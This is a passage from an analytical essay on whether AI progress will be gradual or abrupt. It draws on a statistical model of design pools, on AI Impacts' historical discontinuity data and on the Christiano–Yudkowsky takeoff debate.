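In the first row of the table, every design from the new approach beats the old record. In the second and third rows, many or most are worse than the record. In the last row, the new approach starts at 20 points and people improve it in random steps of 0 to 5 points, with all sizes equally likely.

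| New approach | Average attempts before it passes 100 | Average first jump above 100 | Worth if the old approach gained 1 point a year | Worth if it gained 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between 100 and 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 years | 500 years |
| Uniform between 0 and 200 | 2 | 50 | 50 years | 500 years |
| Between 0 and 200, α = 10 | 1,024 | 9.1 | 9 years | 91 years |
| Starts at 20, steps of 0 to 5 | 33 | 1.7 | 1.7 years | 17 years |

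(The number of attempts in the last row counts only successful steps, and the years ignore the time since the last record.)

The first two rows have the same jump, so a new approach can start out worse on average and still overtake the old one abruptly. The size of the jump depends on the new pool's mean excess above the old record. With α = 10, only one design in 1,024 beats 100, and most of those beat it only slightly. Progress after that is also slow, with the best design averaging about 124 points after 10,000 attempts and 152 after a million.

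Step draws make the switch smoothest, because nobody can pass the old record by more than one step. When step sizes are uniformly distributed, the average overshoot is a third of the largest step.

In the last column, the old approach had slowed to 0.1 points a year, so even the smooth switch in the last row counts as a moderate discontinuity. The faster progress afterwards is more important. With four successful steps a year, the new approach gains 10 points a year, a hundred times the old rate, until it gets near its own ceiling. A chart would show a sharp bend with hardly any jump.

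### What past technologies did

The AI Impacts survey includes switches of every kind. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are close to the abrupt case. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1986 a new copper-oxide material raised it by 26 years' worth of progress at that rate, and in 1987 a related material added another 140 years' worth, or about 57 kelvins. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvins a year, a rate at which a gain of 57 kelvins would take only ten years.

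The land speed record for jet-propelled cars looks more like the bend. The record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, and soon after the first jet car it was rising by 164 miles per hour each year. The first jet car didn't produce a discontinuity of ten years or more, but two later ones produced discontinuities of 12 and 13 years.

Whether progress in aeroplanes was gradual or abrupt depends on the measure. Airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 had only one discontinuity, of 19 years. But early aeroplanes couldn't cross the Atlantic, so they didn't count in the record for carrying a military payload across it until the first non-stop flight in 1919. That flight was a discontinuity of 351 years on that measure, although aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years.

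Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

Some new approaches caused no discontinuity on the measures AI Impacts chose. Transatlantic cables changed from copper to optical fibre without a jump in total bandwidth equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, didn't produce a jump that large in error rates either. The AlexNet case is weak evidence, because the earlier trend covered only two years of a contest.

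A big jump also doesn't require a new approach. Guns were centuries old by 1918, but a much bigger one, the Paris Gun, fired shells that year to a height of 42 kilometres, a discontinuity of 227 years in altitude.

On average, large discontinuities that clearly broke with a trend accounted for 14% of its total progress. Most progress came in smaller pieces, even though AI Impacts had looked for trends with jumps.

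The most useful comparison in the AI Impacts survey is between features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and measures close to what the product is for, such as the cotton one worker can clean in a day. Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of 16 trends in product features and in none of the six trends in product performance. The sample is small, and several of the 16 are different ways of measuring the tallest structure, so they aren't independent. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people work steadily on the things they care about most and neglect large possible gains elsewhere.

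### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano's case for gradual progress relies on this kind of steady work. Many groups are looking for anything that makes AI more useful, and a better approach usually works badly before it works well. So somebody will be using a mediocre version before anyone has an excellent one. In terms of the two pools, people draw from the new pool early and pass the old record by a small margin.

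He doesn't expect the result to be slow. He counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than 20 years.

Yudkowsky, who expects more abrupt gains, points to human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same structure, but only humans have built cities and rockets. A modest change in design seems to have raised the ceiling a great deal. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so it could easily leave large gains in that ability unused for a long time. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so they would find such gains sooner.

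I think the AI Impacts comparison favours Christiano's reply for abilities that developers measure and try to improve.

It is less reassuring about abilities that appear as a side effect. For instance, a company may train a model to write software and find that the model has also become much better at breaking into computers.

Yudkowsky also compares AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next. If k is 0.99, a thousand generations reduce the number of neutrons by a factor of about 23,000, and if k is 1.01, they multiply it by about 21,000. A small improvement in the pile that raises k above 1 therefore turns decline into growth. AI that speeds up AI research might cross a similar threshold.

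One reply is that k itself rises smoothly. Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, so they could predict when it would sustain a chain reaction. AI developers have no equally reliable measure of how close they are to such a threshold. Jones's theorem also limits the analogy, because faster research means more draws, and more draws can't carry results past the ceiling of the current pool. A long chain reaction in AI progress would require either a distant ceiling, as Davidson and colleagues' estimates would allow, or a supply of new approaches.

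Christiano's argument also needs somebody to keep working on a new approach while it is still worse than the old one, for long enough that others notice. Yudkowsky doubts that research is so efficient. The amount of warning also depends on the pace of experiments. In the example with α = 10, the new approach needs about 1,024 attempts to overtake the old one. A field that makes 100 attempts a year would take about a decade, which gives plenty of warning. At the pace of the AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, which made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, it would take about a day and a half.
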